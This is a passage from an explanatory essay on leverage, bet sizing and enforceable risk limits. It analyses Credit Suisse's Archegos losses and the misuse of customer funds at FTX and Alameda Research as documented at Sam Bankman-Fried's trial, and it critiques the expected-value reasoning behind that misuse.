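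Kaplan also rejected the argument that customers would eventually get their money back. In remarks quoted by DL News, he said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence. Customers whose money is used this way bear the losses if the bet fails and get no share of the winnings if it succeeds, so they have been harmed even when the thief wins.

### Firm rules or better calculations

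If Bankman-Fried's only mistake was misjudging the chance of being caught, a better estimate would have stopped him. Many people think it's wrong to take other people's money however the calculation comes out. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge Kaplan seemed most struck by Bankman-Fried's commitment to expected value instead of morality.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that framework (Fortune, 2023). His views gradually made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal", she said in testimony quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie,’*. She had pleaded guilty and had some reason to blame his ideas, but the change she describes is plausible.

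Two months before FTX failed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warned effective altruists about this sort of reasoning. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he argued that maximising one thing means sacrificing everything else, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists disagree deeply about what "the most good" is, and nobody can measure it reliably.

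He also thought it was unclear whether utilitarianism requires people to keep promises and be honest. Even if 80% of utilitarians concluded that it does, he wrote, the other 20% would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest. Their behaviour might change the calculation for everyone else, because honesty works better where it is common. A commenter on the essay disagreed about the main danger, saying that effective altruists feel more pressure to be moderate than extreme, since most want to be liked and to live normal lives.

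After FTX collapsed, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and an adviser to FTX's Future Fund, appealed to firm rules. He wrote that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* notes that some people found this odd, because MacAskill defines effective altruists as people who try to do as much good as possible. The two positions are compatible if people do as much good as they can without breaking certain rules. But someone who holds both is no longer simply maximising good, and has to explain where the rules come from.

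A committed maximiser can reply that the rules are unnecessary, because fraud destroys trust, usually comes out and does enormous damage, so anyone who calculated correctly would already avoid it. On this view, Bankman-Fried miscalculated. Karnofsky accepts that dishonesty would probably be bad for most goals an effective altruist might have. But he doubts this argument is convincing enough to restrain everyone, and thinks spreading a goal widely can harm that goal. He also thinks honesty is good for its own sake.

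The reply is right about correct calculations, but people have to act on their own, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose that taking money for a good cause would do more good than harm in 10 of 1,000 cases where someone is tempted to do it. If the person judges each case correctly 95% of the time, they will approve 9 or 10 of the good cases and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so roughly five out of six of the thefts they approve will be mistakes. If a mistaken theft does as much harm as a justified one does good, they would have to be right more than 99% of the time to do better than a person who never steals.

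The figure of 10 in 1,000 is made up, and the argument is weaker if justified cases are more common or do far more good. The same reasoning supports shrinking a measured edge of 18%, because a favourable result is usually an error when real cases are rare. A utilitarian can accept this argument and follow a firm rule for utilitarian reasons. They would still disagree with someone who thinks the 10 thefts are wrong too, but both would behave the same way.

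The rule also has to allow ordinary borrowing, since every leveraged trader puts lenders' money at some risk. It could require the trader to disclose that risk to the lenders and get their agreement. The lender in the $10 bet has agreed to the risk if they charge 11% and know what the trader is buying. But if an exchange promises to keep a customer's deposit safe, the customer hasn't agreed to let the exchange risk it, even if the exchange expects to make a profit and pay everything back.

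## Setting limits that hold under pressure

A trader can correct an overestimated edge, allow for margin calls, count everybody's losses and still ignore the resulting bet size when a bigger bet looks irresistible. Limits can prevent this only if they are enforced. In March 2021 the bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Bill Hwang's private investment firm Archegos Capital Management. Archegos had been over the bank's limits for most of the previous year.

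### Writing down what would refute the edge

Before trading, a trader can spend about an hour writing down the edge they think they have and the result that would make them stop believing in it. If they don't specify that result in advance, they can explain away any loss.

Darmanin set thresholds before testing popular trading signals. A signal had to beat a comparable investment by one percentage point a year after costs and have less than a 10% chance of a forced liquidation within a quarter. A return below the threshold refuted a signal only if the whole confidence interval lay below it; otherwise the result was inconclusive. The thresholds were partly arbitrary, and changing one moved the number of refuted signals from four to three or five. But a trader who fixes a threshold beforehand can't later pick one to justify the trade.

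Disproving an edge directly takes too long to protect anyone. Suppose a trader claims an annual edge of 8% with a volatility of 20%, and promises to quit if the average annual return over four years is below −12%, two standard errors below the claim. A strategy with no edge would pass that test 88% of the time.

It helps to write down the assumptions that can fail sooner, such as volatility, the price at which the trader could sell, and which other holdings would fall at the same time. A trader can learn from three months of daily prices that volatility is 35%, not 20%. For any given edge, that difference alone cuts Kelly leverage by two thirds.

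### Scoring past forecasts

A common way to score a trader's earlier probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the trader says *q* and the true probability is *p*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

A lower score is better. The first term on the right comes from chance, and nobody can remove it. The second penalizes error in the stated probability and disappears only when *q* = *p*, so exaggerating never improves the average score. A trader who assigns a 70% probability to events that happen half the time averages 0.29, while one who says 50% averages 0.25.

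A logarithmic score converts the same error into money. On an even-money bet, a Kelly bettor who believes *q* stakes 2*q* − 1 of their wealth, so Kelly's growth formula becomes

growth per bet = *p* log(2*q*) + (1 − *p*) log(2(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at 70% and *p* at 50%, the bettor's wealth shrinks by about 8% per bet. If *p* really were 70%, it would grow by about 9%.

Keeping score has few drawbacks besides some embarrassment, but it is easy to cheat. A trader can improve the average by adding nearly certain forecasts or leaving out trades they regret, so they have to decide which trades count before knowing the results.

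A good score on ordinary trades is also weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events. Credit Suisse estimated each client's "potential exposure", the loss that the bank should exceed only 5% of the time if the client defaulted. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), written for a special committee of its board, the estimate for Archegos was close to zero three weeks before the default. Large clients default so rarely that the bank could not have learned much by scoring such estimates.

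### Capping leverage by a stress loss

Forecasts can stay wrong for years, so the trader also needs a limit that doesn't depend on them. Suppose they want to survive a fall of *d* in the asset without a margin call, and the lender requires equity of at least a share *m* of the assets. For each $1 of equity and a leverage of *L*, the fall leaves assets of *L*(1 − *d*) and equity of 1 − *Ld*. The trader therefore needs

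1 − *Ld* ≥ *mL*(1 − *d*), or *L* ≤ 1/(*d* + *m*(1 − *d*)).

If a broker requires equity of at least 15% of a position's current value, a trader can withstand a 50% fall in price without a margin call only if the initial leverage is about 1.74 or less. This limit doesn't depend on the trader's estimated edge, so becoming more confident gives the trader no reason to borrow more.

This cap barely reduces growth if the edge is ordinary. With a true edge of 8% and a volatility of 20%, it lowers the growth rate from 8% to 7.9% a year. If the true edge is 16%, it lowers growth much more, from 32% to 22%.

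The weak point is the choice of *d*. Credit Suisse had tested Archegos against a crash of 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. In August 2020 the loss in that test was almost three and a half times the limit, so the business asked to use a milder "Bad Week" scenario, with falls of 20% and 30%. The risk department agreed, but the loss in the milder test was still nearly twice the limit.

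Both stress tests moved every share in a market by the same percentage. Archegos could therefore improve its results by betting against a stock index while keeping huge positions in a few companies. One of those companies, Tencent Music, fell 20% on 24 March 2021. A stress test for a concentrated portfolio should assume that the largest holdings fall and the hedges don't help.

### Matching loans to the time needed to sell

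A position that passes the stress test can still fail if the lender demands repayment before the trader can sell. Suppose the $400 million position is in an asset with $100 million of trading a day, and the trader can sell a tenth of that daily without moving the price much. Selling everything would take 40 trading days, so a loan that the lender can recall in three days is much too short.

In January 2021 Archegos estimated that it would need two weeks to a month to sell its portfolio, up from a few days in earlier years. Credit Suisse could demand more collateral on three days' notice. Archegos held similar positions at its other banks and had no agreements to stop them from raising their demands at the same time. An analyst at Credit Suisse warned in February that this could force a liquidation. After the default, the bank needed almost four weeks to sell 97% of its share of the positions.

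Longer loans are more expensive. An extra percentage point on a $300 million loan costs $3 million a year, which would cut the trader's expected gain from $32 million to $29 million. The lender may also be allowed to end a longer loan early if the trader suffers large losses, which is when the trader most needs the loan. When Archegos's equity fell from about $3.5 billion to $2 billion in early 2020, Credit Suisse gained the right to end its contracts with Archegos early, though it chose not to.

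Fixed terms that protect the borrower can endanger the lender. Archegos mostly used swaps, contracts in which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a share and Archegos paid the bank any losses. The swaps typically ran for two years, and the initial collateral stayed the same in dollars. If the share price doubled, that collateral fell by half as a percentage of the position.

### Deciding in advance when to cut

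Traders tend to hold on to losing positions and sell winning ones, which economists call the disposition effect. Heimer and Imas argue in *Doing Less with More* that borrowing makes this worse by letting people put off taking a loss. They found that currency traders did better after a legal cap on leverage because the traders became more willing to sell at a loss. They saw the same effect in a controlled experiment. Archegos had no stop-loss limits, which are rules for selling after a loss of a set size.

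An obvious objection to such a rule is that it sometimes makes traders sell at low prices. The cost is easy to calculate. The trader with $100 million of equity and a $400 million position will get a margin call if the price falls by just under 12%. Suppose they commit to selling half the position if the price falls by 6%, and the sale costs 1% of its value.

| What the price does after falling 6% | Equity without the rule | Equity with the rule |
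|---|---|---|
| Recovers to where it started | $100m | $86m |
| Falls to the margin-call level first | $18m | $63m |

The $18 million figure is based on the earlier example's forced sale at a 10% discount. With a true edge of 8%, a volatility of 20% and bell-curve returns, the price has about a 45% chance of reaching the margin-call level before it recovers. The rule leaves the trader about $12 million better off on average. The trader chooses between selling some of the position early and risking that the lender sells all of it later.

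This reply depends on the forced sale being expensive. If the lender could sell everything at the market price, the rule would cost about $3 million on average, and the objection would be right. The objection is also right for someone without debt, because nobody can force them to sell.

Automatic sales can happen at a worse price than planned, too. In an example from *Autodeleveraging*, an exchange plans to close a $10,000 position, backed by $1,000 of the trader's money, after a fall of 9%. The price drops 12% before the exchange can act, so the trader loses the full $1,000 and the exchange is $200 short. Automatic rules can also cut positions more than necessary. On 10 October 2025, the crypto exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes to cover losses, and took at least $45 million more from profitable traders than it needed. Selling in several small steps, well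 before the lender's limit, reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

### Giving someone else the power to enforce

Traders can cancel rules they wrote themselves, so someone else needs the power to stop the trade. Even then, limits can go unenforced, as they did at Credit Suisse, where several people could have stopped the bank's trades with Archegos.

Until 2019, Archegos posted collateral, or margin, of about 20% on its swaps with Credit Suisse. The bank cut the rate to 7.5% after Archegos said another bank offered better terms. Archegos agreed to post extra margin on any holding larger than two days' trading in the share, but Credit Suisse never required it. By September 2020 the average rate was 5.9%. If Archegos stopped paying, a fall of about 6% in the shares would use up the margin.

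Credit Suisse recorded the breaches as they happened.

| Date | Measure | Limit | Actual | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | $20m | $203m | Kept the existing margins |
| July 2020 | Stress loss | $250m | $828m | Discussed a new margin scheme and never adopted it |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | $20m | $528m | Told traders not to add to some positions |
| September 2020 | Stress loss, milder test | $250m | Nearly $500m | Sent the case to a committee, which set no deadline |

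In early 2021 the bank lowered its credit rating for Archegos while raising the two limits to $50 million and $500 million. Archegos stayed over the stress limit.

The unit that set margins could have demanded more margin on three days' notice, but staff considered this a "nuclear" option. The unit's head had previously handled sales to Archegos. The independent credit department set the limits, then accepted the business's reasons for exceeding them. One of the department's analysts complained in September 2020 that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left. The two heads of the division each said somebody else was responsible for the American swaps business.

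In February 2021 the credit department suggested asking for another $1 billion in margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and settled for $500 million. Staff had also calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share account to its swaps would require about $3 billion more. On 8 March the senior committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks made no progress by the middle of the following week, but the bank never collected it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of gains, as the contracts required, without using its right to call for new margin.

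Archegos's largest holding, ViacomCBS, then began to fall. On 25 March Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion, which Archegos couldn't pay. Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions, counting bets on falling prices, and $9–10 billion of equity. Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning.

An extra $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half the loss. Archegos had told the bank in February that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare collateral, so it could probably have paid. But a large demand might have set off the collapse earlier, and the committee declined to guess how much the bank could have saved. Other banks required more margin from Archegos, and Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo reported no material loss. Nomura still lost about $2.9 billion, so better margin terms did not fully protect banks.

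A bank's account of its own failure deserves some suspicion, but British and American regulators also sharply criticized how Credit Suisse ran the business, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*. The main cost of enforcing the limits would have been losing Archegos as a client, which brought in $16 million in 2020. At that rate, the bank would need more than 340 years to earn back its loss. The people who could have acted had little of their own money at risk. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, the bank ousted nine executives and recovered about $70 million of pay, which is just over 1% of its loss.

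Afterwards Credit Suisse planned to report large breaches to its executive board if staff had not fixed them within five days. A deadline like that is harder to ignore than a weekly report. An automatic ban on new trades would be stronger still, provided nobody could exempt a favoured client, as FTX exempted Alameda from its controls. The chief risk officer Aschenbrenner plans to hire at Situational Awareness will likewise matter only if that person can overrule him.

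### Legal caps for small traders

Small traders can't negotiate with a regulator as Archegos did with its bank. In August 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) capped their leverage on contracts for difference, which pay the change in an asset's price. The caps were 30:1 for major currencies, 5:1 for individual shares and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. ESMA (2018) cited national studies in which 74–89% of retail accounts lost money.

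Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, compared 28,694 traders under the European rules with 21,002 customers of the same broker elsewhere. The European traders' average leverage on shares fell from 6.6 to 4.7. They moved to shares that were about 7% more volatile and traded more cryptocurrencies, but their total risk still fell and their returns improved. Those who had used the most leverage shifted most to risky assets, and their returns did not improve. A stress-loss cap would close this loophole, because it permits less leverage on riskier assets, which have a larger assumed fall.

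In 2010, American regulators capped leverage in retail currency trading at 50:1 on major currencies and 20:1 on others. The cap seems to have helped the heaviest borrowers more than other traders. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared American traders with European traders, who had no such cap at the time. The most leveraged Americans had been losing 44% a month, and the cap reduced their losses by about 40%. Most of the improvement came from trading less and paying less in trading costs, as their choice of trades hardly improved. Regulators had announced the plan months earlier, but the announcement alone had no effect.

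The Australian figures look even better. ASIC (2022), the country's financial regulator, reported that after it introduced similar caps, retail customers' net losses fell by 91%, from $372 million to $33 million a quarter, and forced closures fell by 87%. Different market conditions before and after the caps could explain part of the change. In Europe, a smaller share of accounts was profitable in the first month of the caps than in the same month a year earlier, according to LeapRate's *ESMA admits*. One month is weak evidence, and the share of profitable accounts doesn't show how much the losing accounts lost.

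The leverage caps probably reduced losses, but they are too loose to replace a trader's own limit. At a leverage of 30, a fall of 3.3% wipes out the trader's entire stake. Even the European maximum of 5 for shares is almost three times the leverage of 1.74 at which a trader survives a 50% fall.

### One position through every check

The trader with $100 million measured an edge of 18% over four years. Kelly's formula gives a leverage of 4.5 for the measured edge and 0.9 for the corrected edge of 3.6%. The table uses a volatility of 20% and a lender who requires 15% equity.

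| | Leverage of 0.9 | Leverage of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $90m | $450m |
| True edge needed for any long-run growth | 1.8% | 9% |
| Chance that the edge is that large | 66% | 11% |
| Stress cap of 1.74 | Passes | Fails |
| Debt | None | $350m |
| Fall that triggers a margin call | None | 8.5% |
| Fall that wipes out the equity | None | 22% |
| Equity after a 50% fall | $55m | Nothing |

Writing down the claim behind each position already shows how the two differ. The larger one needs an edge above 9%, and on the corrected estimate the probability of that is only 11%. The trader's past forecasts may also count against the larger position. If earlier strategies earned about a fifth of their measured edges, the record supports an edge of 3.6% rather than 18%.

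At a leverage of 0.9, a 50% fall in the price costs $45 million and leaves 55% of the equity. At 4.5, a 22% fall wipes out the equity. If nobody sold before the price had halved, the lenders would lose $125 million.

With the larger position, the trader also needs a loan that lasts until the position is sold. If the asset trades $100 million a day and the trader can sell a tenth of that, selling the whole position takes 45 trading days. Even with a true edge of 3.6%, the chance of a margin call within a year is about 60%, so the trader needs a rule for cutting the position well before the price falls 8.5%.

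The smaller position has no loan to recall. After a 50% fall, the trader has $45 million in the asset and $10 million in cash, a leverage of 0.82. The adjustment rule then requires buying about $4.5 million more of the asset to return to 0.9, so the objection about selling at low prices doesn't apply.

If the edge really is 18%, the smaller position would grow at about 15% a year, compared with 40% for the larger one. A trader who has just had a good year will find that a persuasive reason to take the larger position and can do so by borrowing $350 million, so someone else has to be able to refuse the loan.

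## What Alameda Research and FTX did

By mid-2022 Alameda Research's largest lender was FTX, which lent it customers' money. Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, so nobody at FTX could refuse him.

Most of the public record comes from Sam Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial. Ellison, who ran Alameda, Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, and Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, all pleaded guilty and testified against him. The prosecutors, Williams, Kudla and colleagues (2024), give the fullest chronology in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum*. They wanted a sentence of 40 to 50 years, but they cite an exhibit or a page of testimony for most of their claims. Ellison is the only source for some of the private conversations below. She was hoping for a lighter sentence, though documents support her on several of the important figures.

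### Arbitrage and a staff walkout

Alameda started in 2017 with arbitrage, buying cryptocurrency where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. It first borrowed from friends and family and later from specialist crypto lenders, according to Ellison's testimony reported in The Block's *Inside the trial* (2023).

Ellison joined as a trader, apparently in 2018, and found the firm "in much worse shape" than she had realised. More than half of the employees quit around then. Alameda was having trouble raising money and its lenders were recalling loans, according to Blockworks' courtroom report, *Ellison*. In the trial transcript on Docket Alarm, she agrees that there had been disputes among the staff and that she was concerned that Bankman-Fried had not told her about Alameda's earlier problems. She learned of those problems only after she joined, so her account of them is partly second-hand.

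If she is right about the loans, Bankman-Fried had seen lenders ask for their money back four years before they did so on a much larger scale.

FTX opened in 2019, and by 2022 its customers were trading $10–15 billion a day, according to Parker. Alameda was the exchange's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. FTX gave Alameda credit to support its orders and positions. Market makers ordinarily use some credit because they keep many orders open at once.

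### The exemption from automatic liquidation

Other customers who borrowed on FTX had to post collateral. If a customer's debt grew larger than the collateral, FTX's software automatically sold the customer's positions. Bankman-Fried described this system to investors as a key way FTX limited its risk.

Alameda was exempt from FTX's usual account limits. Wang testified that he changed the exchange's code on Bankman-Fried's instructions, and an exhibit documents the changes. One let Alameda's balance fall below zero, another switched off automatic liquidation for its account, and a third gave it a credit line. Bankman-Fried had the credit limit raised over time to $65 billion. FTX's revenue was about $1 billion a year, so it could have funded a loan near that size only from customers' deposits.

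Because nothing forced Alameda to sell, it could keep a losing position open however large the loss grew, and any money it couldn't repay would be missing from other customers' accounts.

FTX also told customers depositing dollars to send the money to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a company called North Dimension. Alameda moved the money to its other accounts and spent it.

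Customers had no reason to suspect any of this. Under FTX's terms of service, the exchange did not own the digital assets in their accounts and could not borrow them. When several investors asked whether Alameda got special treatment, Bankman-Fried and his staff told them it didn't.

Ellison testified that Alameda sometimes used the credit line for ordinary arbitrage, borrowing tokens on FTX to sell elsewhere at a higher price. She knew the tokens belonged to customers because they did not appear on FTX's balance sheet. In 2020 she asked Bankman-Fried whether auditors would notice the arrangement, and by her account he told her not to worry because they wouldn't look at it.

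In 2021 an FTX user manipulated the market in a cryptocurrency, probably MobileCoin, and caused a large loss on the exchange. Bankman-Fried moved the loss to Alameda so that it would not appear in FTX's accounts. FTX advertised an insurance fund to cover such losses, but the amount shown on its website was invented and larger than the fund's actual balance.

### FTT as collateral

FTX issued its own token, FTT. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried came up with it when Alameda was struggling to find new lenders, and that Alameda received 60–70% of the tokens for free. He told her to list them on Alameda's balance sheet at their market price, which made the firm look much richer. Alameda then pledged FTT as collateral for loans of dollars, bitcoin and ether from Genesis, BlockFi and other crypto lenders.

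Such collateral can sell for far less than its value on paper. Suppose a company creates 100 million tokens, keeps 65 million and lets the public trade the rest. If the price is $20, its 65 million tokens are worth $1.3 billion on paper. But if the public usually buys only a few million dollars' worth a day, the company could not sell them all for anywhere near $20 each.

The company can also make itself look richer cheaply. If it spends $5 million on tokens and pushes the price up to $22, its existing holding rises in value by $130 million.

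Ellison testified that Alameda did support the price of FTT. She said Bankman-Fried told her to buy FTT if the price fell below $1, a level he considered "psychologically important", and was upset when she discussed this in front of other employees. Later, when the price was much higher, she said he told her to buy whenever somebody sold a large amount or the price was falling.

She called FTT and similar tokens "Samcoins". Alameda held others, including Serum, Maps and Oxygen, which also had close ties to Bankman-Fried and were hard to sell in large amounts. White reports in *The FTX trial, day five* that when Bankman-Fried's lawyers suggested Alameda had been solvent at market prices, Wang repeatedly answered that it could not have sold the tokens at those prices.

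FTT was also weak collateral for a loan to Alameda because its price depended on confidence in FTX. If Alameda got into trouble, FTT was likely to lose value at the same time.

### Buying out Binance

The first very large use of customers' money came in mid-2021, when Bankman-Fried wanted to buy back the FTX shares held by Binance, a rival exchange that had been one of FTX's earliest investors. The shares were worth about $2 billion, roughly twice FTX's annual revenue.

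Ellison testified that she warned Bankman-Fried that Alameda couldn't afford the purchase without borrowing from FTX. She said he answered that this was okay because the deal was really important. Her testimony is the only evidence of the conversation, but financial records show that customer deposits paid for part of the deal and that Bankman-Fried personally directed the transfers. Alameda's account didn't have enough money, but the transfers went through because of the code change that let its balance fall below zero.

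In early 2021, the Chinese government froze about $1 billion of Alameda's assets during an investigation into somebody who had traded with the firm. Williams and colleagues say that Bankman-Fried got the assets released by bribing Chinese officials with $150 million. Ellison testified that she inferred the payment was a bribe, though nobody told her so outright. She recorded it as "the thing?" in her list of Alameda's large gains and losses. The jury heard this evidence but was not deciding a bribery charge.

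### Borrowing as much as possible

By late 2021, Alameda's equity was more than $40 billion at market prices. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried was telling her to borrow as much as she could, on any terms she could get.

Most of the loans on offer were open-term, so lenders could recall them at any time. Ellison testified that she worried about putting the borrowed money into young companies whose shares Alameda might not be able to sell for years. She said Bankman-Fried was more willing than most people to take a risk if he thought it had "positive EV", or positive expected value.

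Ellison also testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, provided that heads made the world more than twice as good. The coin-flip remark closely matches what he had said in public about a similar game with a 51% chance of winning.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried also told her he had a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States.

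### Ellison's analysis of another $3 billion

In the autumn of 2021, Bankman-Fried asked Ellison what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments (stakes in young private companies). He gave her a list of bad scenarios to consider, including a fall in the price of FTT. She did the analysis in a spreadsheet that became a trial exhibit, so there is evidence of it besides her memory.

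She started with what Alameda already owned and owed. Not counting FTT, Solana, Serum and other tokens linked to FTX, the firm's net asset value was minus $2.7 billion. If that figure and the $40 billion are from about the same time, those tokens were worth over $42 billion on paper, more than Alameda's entire net worth.

At market prices, Alameda's tokens could still have lost more than 90% of their value before its debts exceeded its assets. But Alameda could use that safety margin only by selling tens of billions of dollars of tokens, and it couldn't find buyers for most of them.

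Ellison then considered what would happen if Alameda invested the $3 billion, markets fell and lenders wanted their money back. She concluded that the investments would make it much less likely, "or almost impossible", that Alameda could repay all its loans if lenders recalled them at once. If the loan terms stayed the same in the worse markets she considered, she put the chance that Alameda could not meet its debts at 100%.

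That was the chance of failure if the bad scenario happened, not a forecast that Alameda would certainly fail. The overall risk also depended on how likely the scenario was. Somebody who gave it a 20% chance would conclude that Alameda had at least a 20% chance of being unable to pay.

Ellison also worked out that if markets fell and lenders recalled their loans, Alameda could repay them only by taking billions of dollars more from FTX's customers.

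She testified that she gave Bankman-Fried the analysis and told him that more venture investments were a bad idea and too risky. She said he did not object to her calculations and wanted to go ahead. Her account of that discussion is uncorroborated, but financial records show the spending that followed.

In January 2022 Bankman-Fried announced a $2 billion fund called FTX Ventures. Ellison said the money came from Alameda, and that Bankman-Fried used FTX's name because Alameda's brand was "less good". Between late 2021 and March 2022, he put hundreds of millions of dollars each into the bitcoin-mining company Genesis Digital Assets, the investment firm K5, the online bank Dave and the AI company Anthropic. He also bought shares in the broker Robinhood and over $100 million of property in the Bahamas, including a $30 million penthouse.

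FTX also inflated the revenue it showed investors. At the end of 2021, Singh followed Bankman-Fried's instructions to add fake, backdated revenue to FTX's books so that the year's total would exceed $1 billion.

### Loans due any day and assets that take years to sell

A hypothetical firm illustrates Ellison's warning. It has $12 billion of assets and $8 billion of open-term loans. It could sell $7 billion of the assets within days, but the other $5 billion would take years to sell. The firm then spends $3 billion of its cash on start-up shares at a fair price. Later, the assets it can still sell quickly lose half their market value.

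| | At the start | After buying the shares | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets it can sell within days | $7bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| Assets that take years to sell | $5bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| Loans the lenders can recall | $8bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| Equity | $4bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| Leverage | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cash missing if lenders recall everything | $1bn | $4bn | $6bn |

Buying the shares quadruples the cash the firm would be short if its lenders recalled their loans. It doesn't change the firm's equity or leverage, so the firm would look no riskier by either measure. After the market falls, the firm still owns $2 billion more than it owes, but it can raise only a quarter of the money its lenders want.

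The firm might raise the rest by selling its start-up shares at a large discount or by borrowing from someone else. But a market fall also puts pressure on the lenders, who may need their own money back, so the firm's assets are likely to lose value in the same weeks that its loans come due.

In November 2022, before Ellison had agreed to help the prosecutors, an employee secretly recorded a meeting where she told staff the "basic story" of Alameda's situation. According to White, she said Alameda had been borrowing through open-term loans since the previous year and using the money for "various illiquid investments", including shares in FTX.

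### The crash of May and June 2022

On 7 May 2022 Ellison sent Bankman-Fried a note on Alameda's risks, in which she wrote, "I think things are going better." She testified that Alameda's net asset value was "quite positive" at the time, though the firm was "fairly leveraged". That month she learned that Alameda had lent its executives about $5 billion, which they had used for venture investments and political donations.

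On the night of her note, the stablecoin Terra, a token designed to keep a steady value, lost its peg. Its collapse set off a crash that destroyed about $45 billion of value and ruined several crypto firms, including the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital and the lenders Celsius and Voyager. Alameda held little Terra but a lot of other cryptocurrency. By June its net asset value had fallen to around $10 billion.

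Lenders recalled nearly all of their loans to Alameda, which had to repay more than $6 billion on demand. Parker links the crash to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises in late summer and early autumn, but the prosecutors' dates of May and June fit better with the collapse of Terra and the loan repayments.

Bankman-Fried asked Ellison, Wang and Singh to work out how much Alameda owed FTX. Their spreadsheet showed Alameda with a balance of minus $11 billion on the exchange and using $13 billion of customers' money. Several witnesses said he reviewed the figures and discussed them with all three. He then told Ellison to "go ahead and return the borrows", meaning the loans from outside lenders.

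Ellison repaid Alameda's lenders, knowing she was using customers' money. She testified that Bankman-Fried knew it too, and that he said Genesis might go under if Alameda didn't repay it quickly. She thought there was some chance he could raise enough money to fix the problem. An analysis of financial records found that about $4.5 billion of the $6.5 billion Alameda repaid, or almost 70%, came from FTX's customers.

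This was very close to the scenario that Ellison had analysed the previous autumn. But FTX had since attracted billions of dollars in new deposits, so Alameda was better placed than she had expected, with enough customers' money available to repay its lenders in full.

Estimates of the amount Alameda was taking differ, partly because they come from different documents. Several of the figures below appear in a passage of the prosecutors' memorandum that HackerNoon reprinted.

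| Date | Customers' money in use | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | About $10bn | Ellison's unaltered balance sheet |
| June 2022 | Up to $12.6bn | Testimony of Professor Easton |
| June 2022 | $13bn | Spreadsheet by Ellison, Wang and Singh |
| 1 September 2022 | $13.7bn | Ellison's spreadsheet |
| September 2022 | About $14bn | Wang's testimony |

Adam Yedidia, a college friend of Bankman-Fried who worked at FTX, testified that Bankman-Fried told him in June 2022 that FTX was "not bulletproof", referring to Alameda's debt to the exchange (Fortune, 2023).

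### Seven versions of a balance sheet

After recalling their loans, the lenders asked for a current balance sheet before lending again. Ellison drafted an accurate one. It included about $10 billion that Alameda had borrowed from FTX, labeled "exchange borrows", and about $5 billion that Alameda had lent to executives. She testified that she had avoided the words "FTX customer money" because Bankman-Fried had warned her not to write anything that could be used in court.

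She told him the draft looked bad and that she didn't think they could send it to Genesis. He agreed and asked her to prepare "some alternative ways of presenting the information". She took this as an instruction to hide the parts that looked bad, according to White's *The FTX trial, day six*.

Ellison made seven alternatives in separate tabs of a spreadsheet, and Bankman-Fried chose the seventh. In that version, she had merged the money from FTX and the loans to executives into other lines, overstated Alameda's assets and greatly understated its debts. She sent it to Genesis and other lenders. The spreadsheet survives, but the account of the conversation about it depends on her testimony.

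The lenders made new loans without knowing that Alameda owed billions of dollars to FTX's customers, who could ask for their money at any time. Several of the loans were still outstanding when Alameda went bankrupt, and BlockFi went bankrupt a few weeks later.

### What they knew by September

In about August 2022, Bankman-Fried told Ellison that Alameda's situation was her fault because she had not hedged enough with bets that would pay off if crypto prices fell. Earlier that year he had suggested betting against the S&P 500 as a hedge. Ellison agreed at the trial that she could have hedged more and sooner. But she thought the "fundamental reason" for the firm's trouble was that it had borrowed billions of dollars in open-term loans for investments it couldn't sell, and that Bankman-Fried had chosen those investments.

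Bankman-Fried gave his side of this argument in a document he wrote for Wang and Singh but did not share with Ellison. He was considering closing Alameda, and wrote that its failure to hedge had cost more in expected value than all the money the firm had ever made or would make.

On 7 September Bankman-Fried discussed Alameda's inability to repay its debt with Ellison, Wang and Singh. Singh then spoke to him alone on the penthouse balcony. By Singh's account, Bankman-Fried admitted that they were "a little short on deliverable", meaning the money FTX owed its customers. Singh asked him to stop spending.

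That same day he directed $45 million to the investment firm Skybridge, and on 26 September he directed $250 million to Modulo Capital, a trading firm. He also made three transfers to an account in his own name, bringing the total to $315 million in less than four weeks.

Bankman-Fried told the jury that he learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX only in October 2022, and that it surprised him. His account conflicted with testimony from Ellison, Wang and Singh, and with a September 2022 spreadsheet that file metadata from Google identified as his work, according to Fortune (2023). He also testified that he believed Alameda could repay customers because it owned about $10 billion more than it owed, and he still defends the claim that it was solvent.

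In October Sam Bankman-Fried was talking about selling FTX shares to raise money, mainly to the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The sale apparently never happened.

### The run on FTX

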